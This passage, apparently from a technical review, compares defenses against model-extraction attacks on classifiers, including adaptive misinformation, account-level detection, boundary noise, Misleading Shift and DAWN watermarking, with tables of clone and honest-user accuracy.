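| Clone: KnockoffNets | 74.44% | 74.13% | 73.61% | 54.98% |
| Clone: ActiveThief, varied images | 74.24% | 69.14% | 59.78% | 50.19% |
| Clone: ActiveThief, uncertain images | 74.21% | 71.61% | 64.84% | 51.07% |
| Clone: Black-Box Dissector | 80.47% | 79.95% | 78.25% | 74.40% |
| Clone: Black-Box Dissector without self-distillation | 79.02% | 78.66% | 73.61% | 61.81% |

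Against the older attacks, the defense hurts the thief more than honest users at most settings. At a threshold of 0.9, honest users lose 6.4 points, while the three clones lose between 19 and 24. The defense also hurts the ActiveThief clones at 0.7, where the KnockoffNets clone loses less than a point. This is probably because ActiveThief chooses informative images, which the service often classifies with low confidence, so more of its queries fall below the threshold.

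Against the new attack, the thief and the honest users lose almost the same amount of accuracy. The clone loses 0.5 points and honest users lose 0.3 at the lowest threshold, 2.2 and 2.5 at the middle one, and 6.1 and 6.4 at the highest. Ullah and Khojasteh would call this no better than deploying a worse model. Most of the attack's resistance comes from self-distillation, since the clone trained without it falls to 61.8% at a threshold of 0.9. *Black-Box Dissector* explains that the false labels act as noise in the clone's training data, and self-distillation keeps the clone from memorizing them. This resembles the averaging that defeats random flips, but it happens during the clone's training and needs no extra queries.

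The *Black-Box Dissector* test may understate how well Adaptive Misinformation works. The paper's description of the defense leaves out the outlier training, and the undefended accuracy it reports, 91.56%, is that of the ordinary classifier used in the rest of the paper. If the testers skipped the outlier step, their detector was weaker than the one Kariyappa and Qureshi designed. Guo and colleagues did use outliers, and in their test the defense lowered the KnockoffNets clone's accuracy by 6.5 points and the defended classifier's by 0.4. In the *Black-Box Dissector* test, the defended classifier lost a similar amount of accuracy but the clone lost only 0.3 points, though the attack images were also different.

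### Judging accounts instead of single queries

A single photograph gives little evidence about who sent it, so the defense in *D-ADD* uses a series of queries from the same account. The owner first passes the training images through the network up to its last layer, which turns each image into a list of numbers called features. For each class, the owner records the mean μ of these features and their covariance Σ, which describes how they spread around the mean.

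The server then keeps the features of each account's latest 16 or 32 queries and groups them by predicted class. For each group, with mean μ′ and covariance Σ′, it computes the distance from the recorded values:

d = ‖μ − μ′‖² + tr[Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½],

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The account's score is the average of these distances, weighted by the size of each group. If the score exceeds a threshold, the server answers with a label picked at random. The owner doesn't need to retrain the classifier, collect outliers or run a second network.

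An added step moves each query's features toward the centers of the classes it resembles, so that honest users' pictures with an unfamiliar background or resolution look less unusual. The features of pictures that resemble no class in particular change little.

The detector separates suspicious queries from honest ones far better than a plain confidence threshold does. When both are set to accept 95% of honest queries, the threshold also accepts 34% of CIFAR-100 photographs sent to a CIFAR-10 classifier, while the detector accepts 0.03%. For CIFAR-10 photographs sent to a CIFAR-100 classifier, which are harder to tell apart from honest queries, the threshold accepts 60% and the detector 5%.

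Random labels become a useful defense again if the owner can detect suspicious queries well. With ten classes, an attacker can no longer average out the noise when 90% of labels are flipped. No owner could impose that rate on every customer, but they can apply it to flagged accounts.

*D-ADD* reports a test against the label-only attack by Sanyal and colleagues, which generates its own images. Clone accuracy fell from 89.0% to 10.2% on CIFAR-10, from 68.7% to 2.9% on CIFAR-100, and from 67.1% to 5.6% on Flowers-17, so the clones did little or no better than guessing. Honest users lost 0.28 points of accuracy on MNIST, 0.37 points on CIFAR-100, and nothing measurable on the other three classifiers. The paper's text gives the worst loss as below 0.1%, which its own results contradict, but the loss is still tiny.

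Those losses are for honest users whose images come from the same source as the training data, but real customers' images often don't. A false alarm is also worse here than under Adaptive Misinformation, because the score applies to the whole account. A wrongly flagged customer keeps getting random labels until their recent images look normal. *D-ADD* does test the detector on honest images from other sources, such as digits from a different collection. At most 6% of attack queries got through when 95% of honest ones did. But that test sets a new threshold for each source, which an owner can't do without knowing what customers will send.

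An attacker can also spread queries across more accounts. To avoid false alarms at the start, the server fills each new account's record with training examples, which makes the first few queries look less suspicious than they should. *D-ADD* argues that an attacker would need thousands of accounts, because KnockoffNets takes 6 million queries and attacks with generated images take 20 million. But its own KnockoffNets tests used 60,000 or fewer. If an account could send 16 queries before the server flagged it, 50,000 queries would take about 3,100 accounts. That many accounts would be a nuisance for a small attacker, but the campaign against Anthropic used about 24,000.

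Attackers with some real data can try to hide unrelated images among real ones. The server judges a window of recent queries together, so a few real images can make the whole window look honest. Suppose one real image in ten is enough to do this with a window of 16. An attacker with 500 real images could then get true answers to 5,000 queries. Shrinking the window to four would cut this to 2,000, but would also leave the server with less evidence about each account.

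In practice, mixing worked poorly for the attacker. An attacker who spread 5,000 real CIFAR-10 images evenly among unrelated ones got a clone with 89.4% accuracy from the undefended service and only 27.5% from the defended one. But a clone trained on the 5,000 real images alone reached 70.5%. *D-ADD* counts this as a success for the defense, because adding unrelated images now hurts the attacker. The attacker can still leave them out, though, and send only the real images, which look like a customer's and should get true labels.

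Ullah and Khojasteh reject detection for the same two reasons, that attackers can use real data and multiple accounts. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls the assumption that attack queries look unusual "increasingly unreliable" and proposes a defense that doesn't depend on it. Other researchers still rely on the assumption. *Model-Guardian* (2025), for example, combines a detector for synthetic images with deceptive answers, and reports better results than eleven other defenses against attacks that use no real data.

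### Misleading thieves of graph classifiers

The idea has also spread beyond images. Wen, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming*, protect classifiers whose inputs are whole graphs, such as molecules with atoms as points and bonds as links. They judge a query by its shape, not by the model's confidence. The server summarizes each graph by how many links its points have, how often linked points share neighbors, and a set of eigenvalues that reflect its overall structure. The owner sorts the summaries of the training graphs into five clusters. For each query, the server measures the squared distance d to the nearest cluster center and computes

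α = 1/(1 + e^(−10(d − τ))),

which is close to zero for familiar shapes and close to one for foreign ones.

The server adds a small fixed vector, multiplied by α, to the values inside each layer of the original network, so it doesn't need a separate misinformation model. The owner trains these vectors in advance to leave the answers to training graphs almost unchanged and push the answers to outliers away from the original ones. Researchers call this method model reprogramming, because it changes how a trained network behaves without changing its weights. In one comparison, it added about 8% to the running time, while Adaptive Misinformation more than doubled it.

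Wen and colleagues ran label-only attacks on four sets of molecules and proteins, using 20 queries for every graph in the owner's training set. They tried three clone designs, and the table shows the most accurate one in each case, since a thief would keep the best.

| Dataset | Honest users' loss: Adaptive Misinformation | Honest users' loss: reprogramming | Best clone: no defense | Best clone: Adaptive Misinformation | Best clone: reprogramming |
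|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 1.2 points | 1.3 points | 88.4% | 81.3% | 75.3% |
| ENZYMES | 2.8 points | 1.6 points | 65.6% | 58.3% | 54.5% |
| NCI1 | 4.3 points | 3.0 points | 78.2% | 76.5% | 65.5% |
| PROTEINS | 0.9 points | 1.3 points | 71.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |

With Reprogramming, the best clone loses between 8 and 13 points, and honest users lose between 1.3 and 3. Wen and colleagues describe honest users' loss on NCI1 as under 2%, but they measured 3 points. Adaptive Misinformation works poorly when moved from images to graphs. On NCI1, honest users lose more than twice as much as the thief does.

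On NCI1, Wen and colleagues varied the query budget from half to five times the standard amount. The clone of the undefended model kept improving with more queries, but the clone of the defended model stayed at about 55% accuracy. The slowdown factor is therefore more than five for any accuracy that the attack reaches at the standard budget without the defense but does not reach with it, even at five times that budget. With two classes, random flipping would need to change about 28% of labels to slow the attack by a factor of five.

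An owner who can spot a suspicious query could also refuse to answer it, which would spare honest users from false labels. Wen and colleagues tried this and report that reprogramming lowered the clone's accuracy more and preserved the service's accuracy better. Refusing lets the attacker see which queries to drop, whereas a false label goes into the clone's training data.

They also tested attackers who try to look honest. The first attacker used a generator trained to imitate the shapes of honest graphs. Its label-only clone of the MUTAG classifier reached 58.8% accuracy, compared with 57.2% for the standard attack with the same clone design. The second attacker, who saw the full probabilities, mixed 10% of private training data into the queries. This raised the clone's accuracy from 60.3% to 63.6% with the defense, and from 76.5% to 81.7% without it. The defense worked well in both cases,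 but even the second attacker sent mostly foreign graphs, which are the ones the defense can detect.

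## The case for changing labels near the boundary or in a coordinated way

Changing labels only for suspicious queries works as long as the owner can tell attackers from honest users. Other defenses treat every customer alike and choose carefully which labels to change. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes their aim as obscuring the true decision boundary. The argument for them is that which labels the owner changes matters more than how many.

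Two small tests in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* illustrate how a few one-sided label changes can hinder a clone at least as much as many symmetric ones. In both, the attacker trained a linear clone on the labels of a linear classifier with three input features. In the first test, the owner changed 14% of the labels, spread symmetrically over the two sides of the boundary, and the clone still agreed with the original classifier on 92% of inputs. In the second, the owner changed only 2%, mostly in favor of the rarer class, and agreement was 90%. The attacker's queries also differed, falling mostly on one side of the boundary in the second test, so the choice of which labels to change explains only part of the difference.

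### The price of one changed label

Suppose the model's label for a given input is right with probability p and the replacement is right with probability s. If the owner changes the label, honest users lose p − s correct answers on average. With two classes, the replacement is right whenever the model is wrong, so s = 1 − p and the loss is 2p − 1. That loss is 0.98 when p is 0.99, but only 0.10 when p is 0.55.

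The accuracy honest users lose equals the fraction of labels changed multiplied by the average net number of correct labels lost per change. An owner who accepts a loss of one percentage point can therefore change about 1% of all labels if each change loses about one correct label on average, or 10% if each loses about 0.1. Random flipping loses an average of 0.90 correct labels per change for a two-class model with 95% accuracy.

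With more classes, the owner can also limit the loss of accuracy by choosing the replacement label well. Suppose a photograph shows a beagle with probability 50%, a basset hound with probability 40%, and one of eight other breeds with probability 10%. Answering "basset hound" instead of "beagle" lowers the probability of a correct answer by 10 percentage points, while choosing at random among the nine breeds other than beagle lowers it by 44 points on average. Eidem and Jacobson (2018), in *Preventing reverse engineering of black-box classifiers*, propose something similar for customers who look risky. The server would answer a small fraction of their queries with a label close to the true one, or with a coarser label that is still correct but less useful, such as "cat" for a tiger. They report no experiments.

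The owner has to know p for each input and usually estimates it from the model's confidence. If the model is overconfident, changing a label may harm honest users less than the estimate suggests, and if it is underconfident, the change may harm them more. The formula also counts all mistakes equally, though a lender may care more about some wrong approvals than others.

### Why attackers value the same labels

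Changing labels harms honest users least near the decision boundary, where the model is least sure. Those labels are also the most useful to an active learner. Suppose an attacker is searching for the lender's threshold w. Once the lender has approved a score of 0.6, the attacker learns almost nothing by trying 0.95. The attacker learns more from scores whose answers they can't predict, and these lie closer and closer to w as the search continues.

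Chandrasekaran and colleagues used the same principle to copy kernel support vector machines, which are classifiers with curved boundaries. In each round, their attack generates random inputs and scores them with the current clone, whose answer switches at a score of zero. It sends the service only the input that scores closest to zero, then retrains the clone with the label it gets back. On a census dataset called Adult, this took 48 queries to reach 98.2% accuracy. An older attack, which locates boundary points by repeated queries, took 10,901 queries to reach 97.0%. On three other datasets, the new attack used 5 to 11 times fewer queries, but its clones were about three or four percentage points less accurate.

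Noise near the boundary should therefore hurt these attackers badly but honest users only a little. It should hurt attackers less if they send ordinary photographs and train a network on the labels, since few of their queries fall near the boundary. In image tests by Oliynyk and colleagues, changing about 1% of labels, mostly ones that a small shift could flip, barely weakened the clones, which fits this expectation.

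### A new classifier for every answer

*Adding Robustness to Support Vector Machines Against Adversarial Reverse Engineering* (Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang, 2014) presents a defense that adds this kind of noise automatically. The owner of a linear classifier learns a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution of weight vectors, with mean μ and covariance Σ, instead of the usual single vector. The owner chooses the distribution so that any vector drawn from it classifies accurately. For each query x, the server draws a new vector w and returns the sign of w · x.

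All these classifiers give the same label to an input far from the boundary, but their labels differ for inputs close to it, so labels change mainly near the boundary. If the weights vary equally in all directions with standard deviation σ, an input of length one at distance z from the average boundary gets a changed label with probability Φ(−z/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 50% on the boundary, 16% at a distance of σ, and 2% at 2σ.

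Suppose the lender's server draws a new threshold for each answer from a bell curve centered on w, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A score 0.1 above w still gets "approve" 98% of the time, but a score 0.001 above it does so only 50.8% of the time. To locate w to within 0.001, an attacker who chooses queries has to tell 50.8% from 50%. The share of approvals among n answers has a random error of about 0.5/√n, so the attacker needs about 3,900 answers to bring the error down to that difference of 0.8 percentage points.

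| Error in the clone's threshold | Queries without noise | Queries with noise | Price with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 40 | 0.4 cents |
| 0.001 | 10 | 3,900 | 39 cents |
| 0.0001 | 14 | 390,000 | $39 |

With the noise, the number of queries needed to reach an error of ε grows as 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε), so cutting the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many queries. The slowdown therefore depends heavily on how accurate a clone the attacker wants. It is a factor of about 6 for an error of 0.01 and 390 for an error of 0.001, but there is hardly any slowdown for an error of 0.05.

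Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested their defense on 15 public datasets against attackers using active learning. According to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the clones' errors were typically ten times as large as when the server used one fixed classifier, with or without independent noise added to its scores. The service lost no notable accuracy.

### Averaging over random inputs

Chandrasekaran and colleagues attacked the same defense with newer methods. They first tried dimension coupling, the active attack that had worked despite 40% random flips. For each input the attack generated, they drew 1,000 classifiers from the server's distribution and counted how many disagreed with the original. On average, about half did. The attack failed because nearly all its queries fell so close to the boundary that the answers carried almost no information.

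Majority voting didn't help either. Proposition 1 guarantees success only if the flip rate stays below one half for every input. Here the rate was around one half, sometimes slightly above, and an attacker can't know in advance which inputs the majority will get wrong. Even if the rate stayed at 49%, an attacker would need about 2,500 times as many answers as without noise.

They then stopped choosing queries and used the passive procedure described earlier, which multiplies each random input by its returned label and averages the results. This works even though the noise varies from input to input. The noise is symmetric around the average classifier, so components parallel to the boundary still cancel. In the direction of the original classifier's weights, each input contributes a positive amount on average, because the true label is always at least as likely as the false one.

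The length of the average also reveals how noisy the answers are. The attacker starts with an assumed upper limit on σ. If the average comes out too short for that limit, the procedure reports failure and the attacker tries another value. When the limit is right, the number of queries needed is proportional to

(d/ε²) · max(1, dσ²) · log(2d/δ),

where d is the number of input features, ε the geometric error and δ the allowed chance of failure.

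The term max(1, dσ²) explains why an attacker can use random inputs despite the noise. In d dimensions, a random input of length one typically lies about 1/√d from the boundary, or 0.125 for the digit classifier's 64 features. With σ at 0.05, the server would change the labels of about 12% of such inputs, compared with 49% for active queries 0.001 from the boundary. Since dσ² is 0.16, which is less than 1, the noise doesn't raise the formula's query count. It would do so only if σ exceeded 1/√d.

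In the experiments, making a clone with a geometric error of about 0.1 took up to 10,000 queries, and making one with an error of about 0.001 took roughly 10 million. If inputs are spread evenly in all directions, the first clone disagrees with the original on about 3% of them and the second on about 0.03%. At Amazon's price, the first costs at most a dollar and the second about $1,000. The active attack on the undefended digit classifier had reached an error of 0.0001 for nine cents.

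The defense thus removed the advantage of choosing queries, which had kept the number needed to log(1/ε), and left a passive attack whose query count grows as 1/ε². Part of that growth comes from the crude averaging method, since better passive methods need only about d/ε queries when there is no noise. In the lender's case, though, the noise causes that growth for everyone. An attacker who sends random scores needs about 28,000 queries for an error of 0.001, compared with roughly 1,000 without noise. That is still only seven times as many as an attacker needs when querying near the threshold.

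Chandrasekaran and colleagues quote general bounds that lead to a similar conclusion. Let ν be the share of returned labels that the best available model fails to match. When ε is much smaller than ν, and ignoring smaller factors, passive learning needs about dν/ε² labels, while active learning needs at least dν²/ε² in the worst case. Choosing queries then divides the number of labels by about 1/ν, but the number still grows as 1/ε². Whether this worst case applies depends on where the errors fall. If labels are flipped at random at a constant rate, the number active learning needs still grows only logarithmically with 1/ε.

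This is weak protection against a thief who wants a useful clone, since 97% agreement costs only a dollar. An attacker who needs a nearly exact copy faces a real increase in cost, though, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues still call noise that depends on the input the most promising direction for defenses.

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, studied a simpler version, in which the server switches at random between two classifiers. If these disagree on a share Δ of inputs and the server uses the first with probability t, the best clone mismatches the server's answers at a rate of Δ · min(t, 1 − t). Two classifiers that are each 98% accurate can disagree on at most 4% of inputs, so the clone's error is at most 2%. This error arises only because the clone can't predict which classifier the server will use. The clone can still be a perfect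 copy of one of the two, which is enough for a thief.

Their tests on spam filters showed the same limit. They trained two classifiers on separate halves of the input features and switched evenly between them. This made copying harder when the owner had little training data, but the benefit faded as more data made the two classifiers more alike. The owner could keep them different by using a worse classifier, but honest users would then get its mistakes.

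### A coin toss across a whole band

Drawing fresh noise for each answer lets the owner reduce the noise gradually with distance from the boundary. The owner could instead pick a region of inputs and answer every query in it with a fair coin toss, so that no amount of averaging reveals the true labels there. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* analyzes this for a two-class service. If a share 2ε of queries falls in the region, half of their labels are changed on average, so the overall label-change rate is ε. If another model of the owner's type gives the opposite labels inside the region and the same labels everywhere else, both models fit the returned labels equally well. An attacker who picks one of the two at random will disagree with the original on an average share ε of inputs, which equals the share of changed labels that honest users receive.

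This result depends on where the region lies. If the lender labels all scores between 0.50 and 0.55 by coin toss, thresholds of 0.50 and 0.55 fit equally well, and the theorem applies. If the region instead runs from 0.45 to 0.55, centered on the true threshold of 0.50, no other threshold reverses all the labels inside it. An attacker can find the region's two edges, where the answers stop being mixed, and guess that the threshold is halfway between them.

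Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *BDPL*, propose a persistent version for such a band. It flips labels at a rate just below one half, with a guarantee adapted from differential privacy that an attacker can't confidently tell whether two queries in the band have the same true label. They report that in three of four pairings of model and dataset, more than 80% of answers stayed unchanged, and usually more than 90%. They also report that clones' agreement with the original on queries in the band fell by up to 12 points.

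### Errors that do not cancel

Averaging works because the errors in different answers are independent. Wang and colleagues use a framework called Model Privacy to study what an owner gains by making the errors depend on one another. They measure honest users' loss by how much the returned answers differ from the model's own, and a defense's strength by how much the best attacker's clone differs from the model in the worst case. They then compare defenses that cause honest users the same loss.

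Much of the theory concerns services that return numbers. If the errors in n answers are independent, the variance of their average shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If each error is correlated with earlier ones, the variance shrinks more slowly. For example, if the correlation between errors k queries apart is k^(−0.2), the variance of the average after 10,000 answers is still about a fifth of that of a single error. With independent errors, it would be a ten-thousandth. Wang and colleagues prove that long-lasting correlation of this kind slows every learning method when the model is a reasonably smooth function.

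At the extreme, the owner adds the same constant to every answer. If the attacker predicts by averaging the answers to the most similar queries, the clone's error stays proportional to the honest users' loss, however many queries the attacker sends. No other defense with the same loss to honest users can increase the clone's error by more than a constant factor over this one.

A defense called Order Disguise can hurt an attacker who fits polynomials more than it hurts honest users. It adds errors shaped like a more complicated curve, so the attacker's method for choosing a model selects a polynomial that is too complicated and predicts badly. In theory, the ratio of the attacker's loss to the honest users' loss can grow without limit. In simulations with a quadratic function, Order Disguise was the only tested defense that hurt the attacker more than honest users. But the owner has to know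 how the attacker learns, and a service that returns only labels can't make the small numerical adjustments this defense requires.

A label-only service can still coordinate its errors by moving the boundary. Wang and colleagues consider a linear classifier that returns 1 when x · β ≥ 0, and have the server return 1 when x · β + c ≥ 0 instead, for some secret constant c. The inputs whose labels change all lie between the true boundary and the shifted one, and their labels all change in the same direction. An attacker learns the shifted boundary as if it were the true one. With independent flips, the clone's disagreement with the original shrinks toward zero as the attacker collects more answers, but with the shift it stays proportional to the fraction of labels changed.

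The theorem assumes that the attacker and honest users send the same kind of queries, drawn independently and all at once from a distribution that covers every part of a bounded input space. It also assumes the attacker fits a linear classifier. It doesn't cover attackers who choose each query after seeing earlier answers. Those attackers can find the shifted boundary faster, but they still can't detect the shift from labels alone.

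The clone still copies the service customers are paying for. To compare the defenses, suppose the lender's true threshold is 0.5 and the model's label for a score x is right with probability 0.5 + |x − 0.5|. The model is right half the time at the threshold, always right at scores of 0 and 1, and right 75% of the time overall. Each defense in the table changes 4% of honest users' labels.

| Defense | Accuracy for honest users | Clone accuracy with unlimited queries |
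|---|---|---|
| None | 75.00% | 75.00% |
| Random flips | 73.00% | 75.00% |
| New threshold for every answer | 74.75% | 75.00% |
| Threshold moved to 0.54 | 74.84% | 74.84% |

Changing labels near the boundary harms honest users far less than random flipping does. But a patient attacker can average out both kinds of noise and end up with a better classifier than the one the owner sells. Moving the threshold is the only defense here that lowers the clone's final accuracy, and it lowers the service's accuracy by the same amount. By Ullah and Khojasteh's standard, that is no better than deploying a slightly worse model. An attacker with some correctly labeled examples could also try moving the clone's threshold back.

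### Misleading Shift

Misleading Shift is the version Wang and colleagues designed for practical classifiers with any number of classes. The server finds the class k that the model predicts most often in a batch of queries. For every query in the batch, it then adds a constant δ to the logarithm of k's probability and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This multiplies the odds of class k by e^δ.

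In a label-only version, the server would return the class with the highest adjusted probability. A label then changes only if class k's original probability was within a factor of e^δ of the highest. With two classes and δ = 1, the server returns k whenever its original probability exceeds 27%, instead of 50%. With δ = 2, the cutoff falls to 12%. If the model's probabilities are accurate, each changed label reduces the expected number of correct answers by between 0 and 0.46 in the first case, and by up to 0.76 in the second. The defense therefore changes labels near the boundary, where each change loses less accuracy, and its errors all push the clone toward the same class.

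Wang and colleagues present the method as an extension of the constant shift. Their theorem doesn't cover it, because the theorem applies only to linear classifiers that return labels and this method returns probabilities. They expect the method to behave similarly, and it did well in their hate-speech experiment (compared with other defenses in a later section).

The shift can also hurt honest users more than the drop in overall accuracy suggests. Suppose a website sends the model 1,000 comments, of which 100 are toxic. The model catches 80 of these and wrongly flags 20 normal comments, so its accuracy is 96%. Misleading Shift then changes 40 "toxic" labels to "normal", of which 28 were correct and 12 were false alarms. Accuracy falls by only 1.6 points, but the model now catches 52 toxic comments instead of 80.

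Because the direction of the shift depends on the batch, an attacker may be able to cancel it. The attacker could send one batch of mostly normal comments and, from a second account, another of mostly toxic ones. With δ = 1, the server would label a comment toxic if its probability of being toxic was above 73% in the first batch or above 27% in the second. The true boundary lies between these thresholds, so the attacker could look for it among comments that receive different labels in the two batches. The owner could prevent this by fixing the favored class in advance, which would also give repeated queries the same answer. But the server would then use one permanently shifted boundary, and the clone would again match the service that honest users get.

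## The case for a few wrong answers that prove theft

Moving the decision boundary lowers the clone's accuracy only as much as it lowers the service's own. Szyller and colleagues designed a system, DAWN, that instead lets the thief build an accurate clone and gives the owner a way to prove later where it came from. They point out that existing detectors catch only certain attacks, and they doubt that any general defense will ever prevent copying.

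The proof is a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies the owner. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) explains that an owner can read some watermarks by querying a suspect model with chosen inputs and checking for particular labels. Earlier schemes trained the owner's model to give odd answers to a secret set of inputs. That works against someone who copies the model file, but a thief who queries the service trains a new network and has no reason to send the secret inputs, so the clone may never learn the odd answers. DAWN instead gives wrong answers to some of the thief's own queries.

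The method helps only if the thief offers the clone to the public, since someone has to query it to prove the theft. Szyller and colleagues exclude thieves who keep the clone for private use, such as preparing attacks on the original.

### How DAWN picks the wrong answers

DAWN uses a secret key to make its answers persistent. A hash function turns the key and the input into a 256-bit number. The first 128 bits determine whether the customer gets a wrong answer. To change a share r of all answers, the server changes those for which these bits, read as a number, are below r · 2^128. It uses the other 128 bits to choose the replacement by shuffling the model's probabilities among the most likely classes. A label-only service then returns the class with the highest probability after the shuffle.

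A thief can't find the planted answers by repeating a query, but might find them by comparing the answers to slightly altered copies of an image. To guard against this, DAWN can first use the middle of the owner's network to reduce each image to a coarse code that similar images share. In a test on handwritten digits, at least 85% of the planted answers stayed consistent under small alterations. But Szyller and colleagues left this step out of their theft experiments.

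The clone learns the planted answers because large networks can memorize individual training examples, including mislabeled ones. The same network can also average out random flips, as found earlier, so it can label new photographs of beagles correctly and still answer "terrier" for the one beagle photograph that the server mislabeled. Szyller and colleagues put 250 wrong labels among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The resulting clone was 90% accurate and repeated 99% of the wrong labels.

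### What the judge checks

The owner keeps a list of the wrong answers sent to each account, and posts a hash of the model and a hash of each list on a public, time-stamped board. The hashes fix the contents without revealing them. If a suspicious service appears, the owner gives the model and the lists to a trusted judge, who checks them against the posted hashes, sends the listed inputs to the service and counts how many of the wrong labels come back. The hashes must be posted early because any two models disagree on some inputs, and an owner could otherwise collect disagreements afterwards and present them as a watermark. The accused can defend themselves by showing that they registered their own model first.

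In the main experiments, the judge rules against the suspect model if it repeats more than half of the planted labels, which is at least 55 of 109. With ten classes, a model that matched each label with a probability of one in ten would match about 11, and its chance of matching at least 55 is about 2 × 10^−26. Szyller and colleagues require such a small probability because they assume a million accounts, and the judge may have to test every account's list. They want the total chance of a false match to stay below 2^−64, which allows about 5 × 10^−26 per list.

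The figure of one in ten is an assumption. DAWN picks its wrong labels from the likelier classes, so an honest competitor's model might match them more often, especially on ambiguous images. But even if it matched one label in five, its chance of reaching 55 matches would be about 10^−12, or a little over one in a million across all the lists.

Most of the 109 planted labels are needed because a clone may not retain all of them. If the judge required a suspect to repeat every one, 26 would give the same confidence, but a clone that lost even one would go undetected.

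### What honest users pay

The server can't tell which accounts belong to thieves, so it gives wrong answers to all of them at the same rate. Suppose the judge needs t planted answers and a thief needs at least N queries to build a usable clone. At rate r, the thief receives about r · N planted answers. Setting this equal to t gives

r = t / N.

Szyller and colleagues invert this ratio in one passage but use it correctly in their results. For a CIFAR-10 classifier that takes 100,000 queries to copy, the rate is 109/100,000, or 0.109%. An honest customer who sends 10,000 images gets about 11 planted wrong labels, in addition to roughly 530 mistakes the model makes by itself.

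The number of wrong answers a particular thief receives varies by chance, typically by about 10 in either direction. An owner who wanted to be nearly certain of planting at least 109 would aim for about 130, which raises the rate to 0.13%.

Szyller and colleagues calculated the rate for six classifiers and then stole each one, with and without DAWN. The service returned only labels in the first three thefts and full probabilities in the last three.

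| Classifier | Thief's queries | Planted answers needed | Rate for all users | Clone accuracy without DAWN | Clone accuracy with DAWN | Planted labels repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST-5L) | 25,600 | 109 | 0.426% | 95.00% | 78.93% | 100% |
| Traffic signs, small network | 25,520 | 47 | 0.184% | 61.00% | 61.43% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 160,000 | 109 | 0.068% | 60.03% | 60.95% | 71% |
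| Traffic signs, large network | 100,000 | 47 | 0.047% | 97.43% | 97.72% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, large network | 100,000 | 109 | 0.109% | 88.27% | 88.41% | 100% |
| Objects (Caltech-256) | 100,000 | 27 | 0.027% | 72.74% | 71.98% | 94% |

With more classes, fewer innocent models would fail the judge's test, because each is less likely to match a planted label by luck. All six clones would fail, since they repeated more than half of the planted labels. The appendix gives 73% instead of 100% for the large traffic-sign network, but that clone would still fail.

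DAWN hardly slows the thief. By the formula for random flips, changing 0.109% of labels raises the number of queries needed by about 0.4%, and the large CIFAR-10 clone was slightly more accurate with DAWN than without it. The exception is the digit classifier, whose clone lost 16 points of accuracy when fewer than one label in 200 was wrong.

Szyller and colleagues don't explain this loss, but it may come from unstable training. In another of their tests, an even smaller digit network trained on 60,000 images, 250 of them mislabeled, reached only 11% accuracy. After a slight change to the training settings, the same network reached 96% and still repeated nearly all the wrong labels. A thief who saw the first result would probably adjust the settings too, so an owner shouldn't rely on the 16-point loss.

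### When a theft takes fewer queries

The low rates depend on the thief sending tens of thousands of queries. If the theft takes fewer, the judge still needs 109 planted answers, so the owner has to plant them in a larger share of the answers all users receive. The table applies the formula to a ten-class model with 94.7% accuracy. For comparison, the last column gives the clone accuracy that Oliynyk and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10 with real images from the same domain.

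| Queries the thief needs | Rate for all users | Benign accuracy cost | Clone accuracy at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45,000 | 0.24% | 0.2 points | 89.4% |
| 10,000 | 1.09% | 1.0 point | 84.8% |
| 5,000 | 2.18% | 2.1 points | 82.2% |
| 1,000 | 10.9% | 10.3 points | 71.3% |

To prove theft by someone who needs only 1,000 queries, the owner has to give honest users a wrong answer to one query in nine. A clone made with that many queries scored 71% and may not be worth stealing, but a thief who had the original's training images reached 82% with the same number. A 100-query attack on a ten-class graph classifier, like those described earlier, would leave too few answers to hold the watermark.

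An owner who kept the rate at 0.109% would plant only about one wrong answer in a theft of 1,000 queries, too few to prove it. Accepting a higher risk of false accusation helps somewhat. With 49 planted labels, the chance of a false match across a million accounts is still below one in a million, but the owner must change 4.9% of the labels in 1,000 queries, and honest users lose 4.6 points of accuracy. It is also uncertain whether a clone would memorize wrong labels at this rate, because they made up at most about 1% of the training data in the memorization tests by Szyller and colleagues.

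Later researchers have often tested theft with fewer queries than the 100,000 in DAWN's main examples. *Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used 25,000 queries against a CIFAR-10 classifier and 5,000 against another ten-class image classifier. DAWN would have to change 0.44% and 2.2% of the answers, respectively, to plant 109 wrong ones in those thefts.

### Splitting the theft among accounts

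A thief who spreads the queries over several accounts gets the same planted answers, because the server's choice doesn't depend on who is asking. The clone carries the same watermark. But each account's list is shorter, so the judge may be unable to match any single account to the clone. To identify each of c accounts separately, the owner has to multiply the rate by c.

Szyller and colleagues calculate that 35 colluding accounts would raise the Caltech-256 classifier's rate of deliberately wrong answers from 0.027% to 0.945%, so honest users would still lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. Of the six models, this one loses the least accuracy when protected. By the same calculation, 35 accounts would raise the rate to 3.8% for the large CIFAR-10 network and to 14.9% for the digit classifier.

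They expect at most a few tens of colluders and suggest asking new customers for a verified phone number or credit card. If a thief spread 100,000 queries over as many accounts as the campaign against Anthropic used, each account would send about four, too few to identify anyone. If the owner could link the accounts by their payment details, internet addresses or patterns of queries, the judge could test their lists together, and the original rate would be enough.

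### Whether the watermark survives

A thief who knows about DAWN will try to remove the watermark before offering the clone. Szyller and colleagues tested several removal methods, and the outcome depended on how much data the thief had. On the three large networks, where the thief had plenty of real images, the most effective methods left clones that repeated only 8% to 23% of the planted labels, well below the half that the judge requires. Those clones lost at most 3.6 points of accuracy. On the three small networks, where the thief had few real images, removing the watermark lowered accuracy by 7 to 22 points.

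Szyller and colleagues conclude that DAWN can't protect a model from a thief with unlimited natural data. They expect it to work better in specialized fields such as medical imaging, where relevant data are scarce and a model may give meaningless answers to random photographs.

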